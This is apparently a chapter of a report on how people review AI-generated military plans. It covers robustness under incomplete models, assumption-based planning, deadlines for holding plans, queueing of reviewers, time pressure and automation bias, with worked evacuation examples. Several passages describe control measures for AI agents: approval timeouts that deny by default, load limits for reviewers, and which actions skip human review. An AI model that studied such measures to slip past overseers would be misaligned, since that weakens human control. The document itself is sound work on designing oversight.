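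Γ covers uncertain numbers, but sometimes the planner's rules are incomplete. Kambhampati (2007), in *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses*, argued that in many fields the first difficulty is getting any usable description of the actions, and that planners should be able to work with a partial one. In the Air Force experiment described earlier, a tool proposed an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. A designer unsure how much cloud mattered could have marked "clear sky" as a possible precondition.

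*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, by Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, turns this idea into a measure of a plan's robustness. Each possible precondition or effect is either real or not, so K of them give 2^K possible versions of the rules. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the versions in which it reaches its goal. In one example, three uncertain preconditions or effects give eight versions, and the plan succeeds in six, so its robustness is 0.75 if all eight are equally likely. If the designer thinks one of the possible preconditions is 90 percent likely to be real, the robustness drops to 0.55.

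One test of the method was a transport problem in which robots load heavy containers onto trucks. Each manufacturer's robots had a 0.7 probability of sharing a fault that prevents them from loading these containers. With five manufacturers available, the planner used 48 actions for a robustness of 0.3 and 66 for 0.4, and its running time rose from about four minutes to nine. Robots from k manufacturers succeed with probability 1 − 0.7^k, so part of that increase was unnecessary: the planner used all five manufacturers when two would have given 0.51. The paper attributes this to a simplification in the search program.

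No plan could reach 0.9, since even five manufacturers give only 0.83. More planning will not help in such a case, so the staff have to test a robot.

The measure also assumes that an action whose preconditions fail has no effect, so the rest of the plan can continue. This is reasonable when a robot cannot lift a container, because another robot can try, but not when a helicopter runs out of fuel on the way to C.

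Calculating robustness is hard for large plans. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) proved in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* that it is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. No known method solves these quickly in every case. Their planner, PISA, uses robustness to guide a partly random search. It handled much larger problems than the earlier method and beat a leading rival in most of the domains tested.

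### Guessed probabilities

All these methods need probabilities, and in war many of those are guesses. The robust planner of Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do uses a probability of one half wherever the designer has not given one.

Staff often need to know only which side of the break-even value the probability lies on. The earlier examples give two estimates of p, the probability that the refuelling point is closed. If it has been open on four days out of five, p is 0.2, exactly the break-even value. But it has also sent no report, and in the example of the 100 supply points, 14 of the 22 silent ones were closed, which would make p about 0.64. The staff don't have to choose between these estimates, because the ambulance plan is at least as good across the whole range. Within that range, an answer from the fuel unit would reduce the number of late patients by between 0.7 and 1.6 on average.

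Sometimes the range includes values on both sides of the tie. If the staff can say only that p is between 0.1 and 0.4, they can compare the possible mistakes. Choosing the ambulances leads to one extra expected late patient if p is 0.1, while choosing the original plan leads to two if p is 0.4. That favours the ambulances, though not by much, and it strengthens the case for asking.

The staff also need to test the estimates of harm in the same way. If four ambulance patients would be late instead of two, the plans tie at p = 0.4, and the original plan becomes better at p = 0.3. The staff would have to question the ambulance drivers as well as the fuel unit.

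### Gaps that fail together

Testing one quantity at a time can miss a combination that breaks the plan. Suppose loading at C takes ten minutes longer than planned. Over three trips this adds 30 minutes, which is less than the 45 available. A headwind that adds ten minutes to each trip would also fit by itself. Together the two delays add an hour, and the last ten patients arrive late.

Twenty assumptions already make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many to check by hand, so people need a shortcut.

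A good way to find missing facts is to look for a single cause that could produce several problems at once. The convoy table assumed that delays occur independently. If one storm delays all six stretches, and such a storm comes on one day in five, the convoy has a 20 percent chance of running late with any allowance under 4.5 hours, so allowing for three delays would not reduce the risk.

The helicopter plan has the same weakness. A planner that treated the three trips to C as separate uncertain values with Γ = 1 would allow for only one slow trip. The total would be 1.75 + 1.75 + 2.5 = 6 hours, and the plan would pass. But a closed refuelling point slows all three trips. The staff should therefore treat the status of the refuelling point as the uncertain quantity and calculate the trip times from it.

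The backup plan can also fail for the same reason as the main plan. Suppose the ambulances need a bridge that has a 10 percent chance of being down, which would make all ten of their patients late. With p at 0.3, the chance that both plans fail is 3 percent if the bridge and the refuelling point fail independently, but 10 percent if only the attack that closes the point can destroy the bridge. In the second case, staff who learn that the point is closed should check the bridge immediately, because the chance that it is down has risen to one in three.

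Marshall gives a larger example, the evacuation of civilians from a country in crisis. The plan may assume that people can reach the collection points and that aircraft can be hired. In a hostile country there may be no aircraft for hire, and the fighting that keeps them away could also stop people from travelling. He also cites Germany's Schlieffen Plan of 1914, which assumed that Britain would stay out of the war and that France would fall within six weeks. Both assumptions failed, and the failures were connected because British troops helped the French hold out.

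### Assumptions that nobody listed

A calculation can rank only the gaps that someone has listed. The robust planner of Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do treats a condition as irrelevant to an action unless the designer has marked it. Reviewers of the Belgrade strike examined the target's military value and the likely damage nearby, but took the target's location for granted. The assumption that the building was the procurement agency would have been the most important one on any list, because the strike made no sense without it.

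Software can recover some missing conditions from past plans. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a program that compares an incomplete set of rules with plans made by people, finds simple additions to the rules that would explain those plans, and then looks for a new plan likely to succeed under all the candidate sets of rules. In tests where researchers had removed features from complete models, the program raised the success rate without adding much to the cost. If experienced crews always called the fuel unit before flying to C, such a program might infer that the flight depends on something there. It could not infer a danger that no earlier planner had met.

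Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can never know when their list of assumptions is complete. They recommend including too many at first, though they consider 2,000 clearly excessive. They want leaders involved in any cuts, since a shorter list limits the options that leaders will see. The list should then carry over to the next round of planning, so that it improves with use. In a 2002 book on the method, Dewar writes that the assumptions that deserve most attention are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan depends on them, and "vulnerable", meaning that some plausible event could make them false.

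For these, the method prescribes precautions as well as enquiries. A signpost is an event that shows an assumption is weakening, such as a missed hourly radio call from the refuelling point. A shaping action tries to keep the assumption true, such as sending a spare fuel truck to the point. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, such as sending ambulances towards C before the staff know whether they will need them. A hedge can help even against a gap that nobody thought of. Ambulances sent because of the fuel would also be useful if the helicopter broke down.

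There is little hard evidence that the method leads to better plans. Dewar and colleagues wrote that no short-term test could prove that it does, and that following one plan for years would not prove it either unless a competing plan ran in parallel. They judged the method by whether planners found it useful, and Army planners did. This is weak support, because people can find a method useful without making better decisions.

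Planners have difficulty finding what they have overlooked in their own plans. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of the later book, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. Marshall suggests using a red team, a group that challenges a staff's thinking, to explore what would happen if an assumption were wrong. The team can also look for assumptions the staff did not list. It should read the plan and write its own list before seeing the staff's, just as an analyst should see a new image without its old label.

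Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many important assumptions are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times. If the staff list 20 important assumptions, the outsider lists 15, and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The lists contain 25 different assumptions, so about five are probably still missing. The true number may well be higher, because the estimate assumes that the two lists are independent and that every assumption is equally easy to spot. An outsider with the same training and maps as the staff will tend to miss the same things. For the evacuation, a pilot who has flown to C or a driver who knows the road would be a better choice than another planner.

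## Deciding before the deadline

The reviewer now has a short list of facts that could change the plan, but the deadline may come before anyone can confirm them all. Besides approving or rejecting the whole plan, a reviewer with the authority to hold it can approve part of it, amend it, or wait for confirmation of one named fact.

### Five choices

| Choice | When to choose it | In the evacuation |
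|---|---|---|
| Approve | Closing any remaining gap would cost more than it is worth | The fuel unit has confirmed that the point is open |
| Approve in part | Some actions do not need the doubtful fact, and starting them takes nothing that the rest may need | Helicopters leave for A and B while C waits |
| Amend | A small change makes the plan work whatever the answer is | The helicopters serving A and B share their trips, which leaves room for extra patients at B |
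| Hold for one named fact | The answer could change the choice and will arrive in time | The staff call the fuel unit about the refuelling point |
| Reject | No small change can repair the plan, or it risks grave harm and nobody can settle the doubt in time | The staff learn that no helicopter can land at C |

The choice between approving and holding depends on the value of the information, V, and the harm that waiting would do. If each minute of waiting does harm d and the answer takes t minutes, holding is worthwhile when

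V > d × t

Suppose a planned strike targets a warehouse whose record is seven years old. At the hypothetical rate of change used earlier, the chance that the building has a new use is about 13 percent. A mistake could kill dozens of people, so V is large. The warehouse will still be there in an hour, so d is close to zero. The reviewer should hold the strike. If the target is instead a mobile launcher about to fire, d may be so high that even a five-minute check does more harm than good.

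V is smaller when the staff can undo the action. They can recall a convoy by radio, for example, so they can let it leave and check a doubtful bridge while it drives. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, defines an action's reversibility window as the time within which someone can undo it without mounting losses. This window closes for the convoy when the trucks reach the bridge, and for most missiles at launch.

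If no answer can arrive in time, the reviewer compares the expected harm of the plan with the harm of dropping it. A reviewer who rejects the plan should give the reason, or the software may produce the same plan again.

An amended plan needs a new feasibility check. A reviewer who moves one trip to another helicopter could easily exceed that helicopter's time limit. In *SARC*'s control loop, a person can modify a proposed action, and the modified action then goes through the same checks as the original.

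### Starting A and B while C waits

Suppose again that only one helicopter can land at C and that ten of the patients there could go by ambulance instead. Trips to A and B do not use the refuelling point, so the reviewer approves them at once, and crews begin evacuating 90 of the 120 patients. The helicopter for C waits while an officer calls the fuel unit.

This wait has two limits. The original plan for C has 45 minutes to spare. The ambulances can leave up to 30 minutes late without making any more patients miss the deadline.

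| Answer arrives after | If the point is open, last lift from C ends at | If the point is closed, ambulances leave |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 h 35 min | In time |
| 40 minutes | 5 h 55 min | 10 minutes too late |
| 60 minutes | 6 h 15 min, after the deadline | 30 minutes too late |

The staff therefore have time for a 20-minute call but not a 60-minute check. The 40-minute case is easy to get wrong because it fits the helicopter's margin but leaves the staff without their backup plan if the news is bad. They could avoid this by sending the ambulances at minute 30 without an answer and recalling them if the point turned out to be open. The hold could then last until minute 45.

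Waiting also uses up spare time that the plan may need later. After a 20-minute hold, C has 25 minutes left for three trips, which is no longer enough to absorb the ten-minute loading delays considered earlier.

The staff might save even those 20 minutes by letting the helicopter take off during the call. It reaches the refuelling point after 25 minutes, so the answer should come before it gets there. The flight loses no time if the point is open, and if it is closed, the crew turn back and land at the hospital at minute 40. Even with 15 minutes on the ground to refuel, two of the longer trips to C would end at 5 hours 55 minutes. The crew would need a clear instruction to turn back if they heard nothing, because soon after the refuelling point they would have too little fuel to get home. They would also face the dangers of a flight that might achieve nothing.

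Partial approval can do harm when the parts of a plan share resources. If all three helicopters could land at C, the staff could use the plan that works even with the refuelling point closed, in which one helicopter flies twice to C and once to A. Those three trips take exactly six hours, so keeping this helicopter on the ground for 20 minutes would ruin the plan. It should fly to A first, which takes an hour and is useful whatever the fuel unit says.

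### When no answer comes

A hold needs an end time and a decision about what happens then. *SARC* gives the example of a company whose software places orders with suppliers. An order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager to respond, and if none does, the system treats the order as denied. The framework requires this default because, if silence counted as approval, orders would pass unchecked whenever the managers were busy.

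Denial is a safe default for a purchase, because the company can usually buy the next day, but it is unsafe for an evacuation because it would leave 30 patients at C. The default for the evacuation should be whichever plan is best without the answer. At the 30 percent chance of closure assumed earlier, that is the ambulance plan. For a strike on a building that may be a school, the default should be not to strike.

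Someone also has to notice when the answer arrives. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied a similar problem with operators who each supervised four simulated drones. Their starting point was a simple formula for the greatest number of vehicles that one person can control:

number = (time a vehicle can manage alone ÷ time it then needs from the operator) + 1

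If a drone can fly alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the predicted number of drones one operator can control is 10/2 + 1 = 6. Any time the drone spends waiting for the operator must be added to the divisor, so a three-minute wait lowers the number to 10/5 + 1 = 3. In the simulation, including the waits lowered the predicted number by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators did not realise that a drone needed attention.

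A reviewer with several plans on hold could lose time in the same way. If the fuel unit answers at minute 20 but nobody reads the message until minute 50, the ambulances will leave too late. Setting an alarm for minute 25 would be an easy precaution.

### How long the checking takes

If a reviewer needs six minutes to check each plan, ten plans take an hour, even if the software generated them in about eight seconds, as in the DASH-2 experiment. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) argue in *Queue & AI* that the bottleneck in such workflows moves from producing the work to verifying it.

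An hour of work fits into an hour only if the plans arrive at convenient times. In practice three may come together after a quiet half hour. Some checks also take much longer than others. For a single reviewer with randomly timed arrivals, Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here m is the average checking time, and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time needed to check the arriving plans. The variable c measures how much checking times vary, and equals their standard deviation divided by their average. If every check takes exactly six minutes, c is 0. If checking times follow an exponential distribution, a common model of variable work, c is 1. With an average of six minutes, more than a quarter of the checks then take under two minutes, and about one in seven takes over twelve.

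Suppose that nine plans arrive per hour and the reviewer can check ten. Then ρ is 0.9 and the average wait is 9 × 1 × 6 = 54 minutes, before a check that itself takes six. The wait rises steeply as the reviewer's spare time runs out:

| Plans per hour | Share of time in demand | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 min |
| 7 | 70% | 14 min |
| 8 | 80% | 24 min |
| 9 | 90% | 54 min |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1 h 54 min |
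| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

If every check took exactly six minutes, the wait at nine plans per hour would halve to 27 minutes, so it helps to pass unusually long checks to someone else. Besides lengthening the queue, working near full capacity may make the checks worse. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time.

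A second reviewer helps a great deal. *SARC* gives the formula for several people who share one queue:

average wait = P/(sμ − λ)

P is the chance that a new arrival has to wait at all, s is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of plans each can check per hour, and λ is the number that arrive per hour. With two reviewers and twelve plans per hour, P is 0.45, and the average wait is 0.45/(20 − 12) hours, or about 3.4 minutes. The wait is shorter partly because each reviewer is now busy 60 percent of the time instead of 90, and partly because they share a queue. With separate queues of six plans per hour each, the average wait would be nine minutes, because one reviewer could sit idle while plans piled up for the other.

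*SARC* recommends comparing the wait with the reversibility window, and the staff should also compare it with the plan's slack. If the helicopter plan joined the first queue, with one reviewer and nine plans per hour, it would have a 55 percent chance of waiting more than 30 minutes. A wait that long would use up the ambulances' margin before anyone opened the plan. With two reviewers and twelve plans per hour, the chance of such a wait would be under 1 percent.

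These figures leave out the extra work caused by missed errors, such as replanning a mission after a helicopter has turned round. Bartolucci and Vivo include this rework. In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15 percent of the drafts contain an error that the review misses and that takes a long time to repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, the calculated wait is 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without, because each long repair delays every task behind it. The AI shortens the queue only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers for this calculation, but a staff could test it by logging how long people spend on each plan, including repairs.

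### Keeping the queue short

When staffs cannot find a second reviewer, they can shorten the wait in other ways, or at least shorten it for the plans that matter most. The table applies each measure to the queue of nine plans per hour.

| Measure | Average wait |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, no measures | 54 min |
| Two grave plans per hour go to the front | 7 min for those, 68 min for the rest |
| Three low-risk plans per hour skip human review | 9 min |
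| Checking standing data beforehand cuts each check to four minutes | 6 min |
| A second reviewer shares the queue | 1.5 min |

A reviewer who sorts by consequence first checks the plans that could do the most harm and are hardest to undo. The average wait across all nine plans is still 54 minutes, but the plans that wait longest are now the ones where a delay or a mistake matters least. A low-risk plan may still have to move up if its slack is about to run out.

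Some plans may not need human review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules, while people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or low in confidence. But the sorting may rely on the same faulty records as the plan. The database listed the Minab school as a naval facility, so a program that looked for protected sites would not have prioritized that target for review. Sorting by type of action is safer, for example by sending every strike on a building to a person, however the database labels it.

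Standing data are facts that many plans share and that change slowly, such as the capacity of a helicopter, the length of a runway or the use of a building. Staff can check them in quiet hours, before any plan uses them. In the table, checking them early cuts the checking time by a third and the wait by almost nine-tenths, because the reviewer is no longer close to full capacity. This does not work for the refuelling point, because a confirmation from last night would be past its age limit by morning. Somebody has to call after the plan arrives.

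When reviewers still fall behind, the software has to produce less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer, risk level and time period. Staff then watch for signs of overload, such as how long items have been waiting, how many approvals are made per hour and what share of planted errors reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority work or bring in more reviewers.

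*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, shows that the backlog grows without limit if, on average over a long period, plans arrive faster than reviewers can clear them. If twelve plans arrive per hour and reviewers clear ten, the backlog reaches twelve plans after six hours, and a new arrival waits about 72 minutes. A short burst above capacity does less damage because the backlog never grows by more than the size of the burst.

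*Flow-by-Flow* also shows that the share of output that people can review must fall if output grows and the number of reviewers does not. If the software doubles its output every year, the share halves every year. A staff that wants a person to check every plan therefore has to limit how many it requests. A simple first step is to ask for the best three courses of action instead of 300, though the staff could miss a good option if the software ranks them badly.

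### What time pressure does to reviewers

A long queue can also make the checking itself worse. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can happen even with a perfectly rational reviewer. Time spent on one plan delays all the others, so the reviewer checks only those that look risky enough. In their model, the reviewer skips any draft whose chance of containing an error is below

θ/(κK)

where θ is the cost of a unit of reviewing time, κ is how quickly review finds errors, and K is the harm from an error that escapes. Congestion raises θ. In one calculation, risky drafts became more common, the queue grew, and the threshold rose from about 11 to 33 percent. The reviewer then passed drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of error without looking at them. The formula also supports sorting by consequence, because a much larger K lowers the threshold.

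Real people may behave differently. In 2009, Mary Cummings's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented an experiment on how time pressure affects the use of planning software. For *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues recruited 18 people, mostly MIT students, and analysed the data from 16. The participants assigned Tomahawk missiles to missions. There were more missions than missiles, and each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Participants could work by hand or ask the software for a set of matches, which always met these requirements but was usually not the best possible.

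Everyone completed two five-minute scenarios. In one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities, so the least important missions became the most important. The participants then had 90 seconds to replan. The odds that they used the software more often were twice as high in this scenario (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but neither their performance nor their way of working changed significantly.

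Boussemart and colleagues suggest that performance may have held steady because the pressure was too mild or because the software made up for it. With only 16 participants, a moderate effect could also have gone undetected. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the software after the change but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The participant who did best under pressure trusted the software, ran it again after the new orders and then improved one pair of assignments by hand.

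This is some evidence that people in a hurry turn to automation, and that doing so can be sensible. We can learn little from it about whether they would notice a bad plan, because the software never broke a hard requirement. The participants were also mostly students, and trained Navy planners might act differently, according to the paper.

Later experiments have included wrong advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft had participants accept or reject software's choice of an uncrewed vehicle for a mission. Participants were less accurate with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. Showing more of the software's reasoning improved accuracy but did not cancel the effect of time pressure.

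It may matter whether people see the software's advice before or after making their own assessment. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the advice came first, the shorter time made performance worse with or without the software. When the advice came after people had inspected the image themselves, the shorter time hurt only those working without the software. Person and software together still mostly did worse than the software alone. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment that instead favored showing the advice first, because people under time pressure decided faster that way and were about as accurate as with the other arrangements.

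Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in about 7 percent of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone followed wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some of the reversals may have been ordinary variation between the two estimates, since pathologists often disagree on this task.

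The one recent study with a military sample, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), measured how responsible participants felt for their decisions and how often they chose to attack. The participants, 36 Belgian cadets and officers, played drone operators who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75 without AI advice and 69 with it. The shorter time lowered the rating from 73 to 71. Salatino and colleagues had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and to influence their decisions, but they report no effect on how often participants attacked.

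More time does not always help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that pressure sometimes improved and sometimes worsened people's use of advice. Most tasks in these studies lasted seconds and involved a single judgment, so they are a weak guide to a six-minute check of a military plan. The results do suggest that a reviewer who has to hurry should have one specific check to make, such as a phone call, rather than a general instruction to be careful.

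### The dispute over speed

Some military decisions leave no time for a review of this kind. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) describes missile defence and similar tasks where seconds matter and commanders must act faster than traditional procedures allow. Even in slower operations, a wounded patient may die while staff confirm a fuel stop. Those who argue for speed can add that reviews tend to grow too long because reviewers are usually blamed for approving a bad plan but rarely for patients who died waiting.

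The opposite argument is that a reviewer in a hurry can approve a plan without checking it. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, cites research showing that people under time pressure use less of the available information and stick to one strategy. His example is the airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had accepted an unexpected direct approach and were short of time. They entered "R" in the flight computer for a radio beacon called Rozo, but in the computer "R" stood for a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft began to turn back while descending among mountains, and almost a minute passed before the crew realised it was going the wrong way.

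Mackiewicz shares this worry despite his emphasis on tempo. He wants humans to verify lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die, and warns that AI could speed up a crisis and leave fewer chances to calm it. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), Cummings, the former Navy pilot whose laboratory ran the missile experiment, says that either a communication delay or a stressed remote operator could put lives at risk.

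Much of the disagreement is about how fast the harm grows while the staff wait, which differs from plan to plan. For station C, the call to the fuel unit takes 20 minutes and prevents an expected 1.4 late arrivals, so it is worth making unless waiting does as much harm as one extra late patient every 14 minutes. The doctor at C can say whether any of the 30 patients are deteriorating that fast. If some are, the helicopter should take off while the officer makes the call.

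The same question weakens the case for hurrying past the warnings, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike. They could argue that the first hours of a campaign matter more than later ones because the enemy soon disperses. That is a good reason to attack missile launchers quickly, but a much weaker reason to rush an attack on a building that had stood in the same place for years.

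## Why reviewers miss errors, and how to present a plan

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a bad plan. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the machine did not flag.

The bias takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on the machine's wrong advice, as when a pilot reports smoke over the refuelling point but the reviewer approves the helicopter plan because the screen lists the point as open. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the fuel unit's hourly call does not come and nobody reacts because the software shows no alert. The staff who planned the Belgrade strike made a similar mistake when their database searches returned no protected site near the coordinates.

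### Thirty pilots and a route between two storms

Two studies of flight planning from the 1990s come closest to the reviewer's problem, because the planning program had an incomplete model of the world. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines, to reroute aircraft around bad weather. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program.

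In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program calculated fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes. The on-request version could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The automatic version had all these functions and displayed a suggested route as soon as the problem appeared.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested a poor route, and one further west was better. The suggested route led east between two large thunderstorms and very close to the forecast position of an intense storm cell. The program had calculated it as if the forecast were certain, although summer storms in Texas are volatile and these two could have grown together. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made each choice on this flight and two others.

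| Version | Portland flight: program's route close to the storm | Oakland flight: faster northern route | San Antonio flight: poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| On request | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Automatic | 9 | 10 | 4 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The difference was between four of ten pilots in one group and one of ten in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30 percent of the time, so the San Antonio result is weak evidence by itself.

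The Portland result is much firmer, since chance would produce such differences less than 0.4 percent of the time. All the routes pilots chose there were reasonable, but the sketching group mostly stayed further from the storm. Layton and colleagues traced this to how the pilots worked. A pilot who draws a route has to choose it one leg at a time. At the point where the route could turn south, the sketching pilots zoomed in, saw how close the turn came to the forecast storm, and began to ask what would happen if the storm moved. Most pilots who received a finished route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed clear of the weather.

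Some of the pilots who accepted the poor route to San Antonio had considered alternatives first. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out at least two different kinds of route in detail, compared with five in the sketching group. Several examined the western route, found moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then accepted the program's suggestion without examining its weather as strictly. One of them said afterwards he would have preferred the western route.

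A reviewer of the evacuation could make the same mistake by rejecting the ambulance plan because the road is slow, then approving the helicopter plan by default. Comparing alternatives helps only if each has to pass the same test.

Removing the suggestions would bring back other errors. On the Oakland flight, four sketching pilots chose a southern route that used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not opened the wind map and did not know about the southern headwinds. On the way to San Antonio, another sketching pilot flew around the entire storm area and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required. The one sketching pilot who took the poor eastern route did so without any suggestion, after choosing each leg separately and never comparing whole routes.

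These results give a rough idea of when automatic suggestions are worth having. Compared with sketching, they kept four more pilots in ten off the slow route from Oakland but put three more in ten on the risky route to San Antonio. Let q be the share of cases in which the suggestion is good, and let a risky plan be H times as harmful as a slow one. The suggestions then do more good than harm if

0.4 × q > 0.3 × (1 − q) × H

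The break-even value of H is 12 if the program is right 90 percent of the time, and 132 if it is right 99 percent of the time. These numbers are imprecise because the groups were small, but they show why a display may suit cargo flights but not air strikes, since a strike on a school is far more than 132 times as bad as an eight-minute delay.

A fourth flight, which had fewer possible routes, showed no clear difference between the versions. The effect therefore depends on the problem as well as the display, and it can be hard for designers to predict. Layton and colleagues had expected the automatic version to mislead some pilots on the San Antonio flight but had not noticed that forecast uncertainty would also matter on the Portland flight.

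Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, added 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground, to the 30 pilots. They concluded that a suggestion early in people's work can change how they understand the situation and which solution looks best to them. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

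### How wrong advice gets through

Most people who follow wrong advice seem not to have looked at the evidence against it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something breaks, a program diagnoses the fault and may suggest a repair. The operator can usually verify the diagnosis by opening two to four readings.

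In one earlier study with this simulation, 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in another, 75 percent did. These people generally accepted the program's diagnoses without checking them properly. Only a minority of the errors came from people who had opened every reading they needed. From their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can end up following wrong advice in three ways. The remedies in the table are inferences, and the researchers did not test them.

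| What happens | In the evacuation | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The person does not check everything | The reviewer never asks when anyone last heard from the refuelling point | Show the date of the last report beside the fuel stop |
| The person discounts contrary evidence | The reviewer hears about the smoke but assumes that the software knows better | Require a written reason for overruling the pilot |
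| The person looks but does not take it in | The reviewer opens the message "no contact with fuel unit" and moves on | Ask a question that only the message can answer |

In the earlier studies, participants were more likely to accept diagnoses unchecked if the program had never failed during their training. Manzey and colleagues then found that failures changed people's behaviour more than a record of reliable advice did. Reviewers should therefore see the planning software make mistakes during training, not just hear in a briefing that it can. Preferably, at least one of these mistakes should be a plan that passes every automatic check but is still wrong.

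### Missiles, ice and a guarded site

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a military version of the flight planners' problem in the early 2000s. The US Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, and expected up to 128 in a single strike. When a new target appeared, someone would have to choose which missile to redirect to it.

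The researchers trained 64 engineering students for about 90 minutes and gave them the problem on paper. A grid showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to redirect each one. Every student worked through one scenario with the grid alone and another in which circles ranked three possible missiles, with a black circle for the best fit and a white one for a poor fit. For half of the students, the briefing for the ranked scenario included intelligence that the ranking formula could not use and that made its first choice wrong.

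The students decided significantly faster with the ranking but were no more accurate overall. They gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024).

That p-value deserves some caution. The test is designed for pairs of answers from the same people, but the students who saw a wrong ranking seem to have been different people from those who saw a right one. The extra intelligence may also have made the problem harder, with or without a ranking. Cummings and Guerlain say that the test does not establish cause and effect.

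They nevertheless chose a cautious design for the next prototype. The software would rule out missiles without enough fuel or the right warhead, and the operator would choose among the rest without a recommendation. The computer would then only apply clear rules, and the operator would have to think about facts it lacks, such as a warning that another target may soon appear.

Experiments with other aids show a similar pattern. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of pilots whose aircraft were collecting ice. One aid indicated where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and performance dropped more with the aid that recommended an action. Many pilots followed its recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

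Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) also found that wrong advice made people less accurate in command-and-control decisions than they were without help. Accuracy fell most when the software named a single best decision.

Researchers disagree about whether a more active aid always causes more bias. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 56 engineering students, found about the same bias whether the program only diagnosed a fault, also listed the repairs, or carried them out after the operator agreed. An earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues found that people checked more when the program would act unless they stopped it, although the groups worked under different time limits. The evidence that wrong advice is dangerous is therefore stronger than the evidence that limiting the software to information will prevent that danger.

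In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If this holds for military staffs, a short introductory course could make reviewers more trusting without making them much better at judging the software. However, the respondents were members of the general public, not officers, and identifying an object is much simpler than checking a plan.

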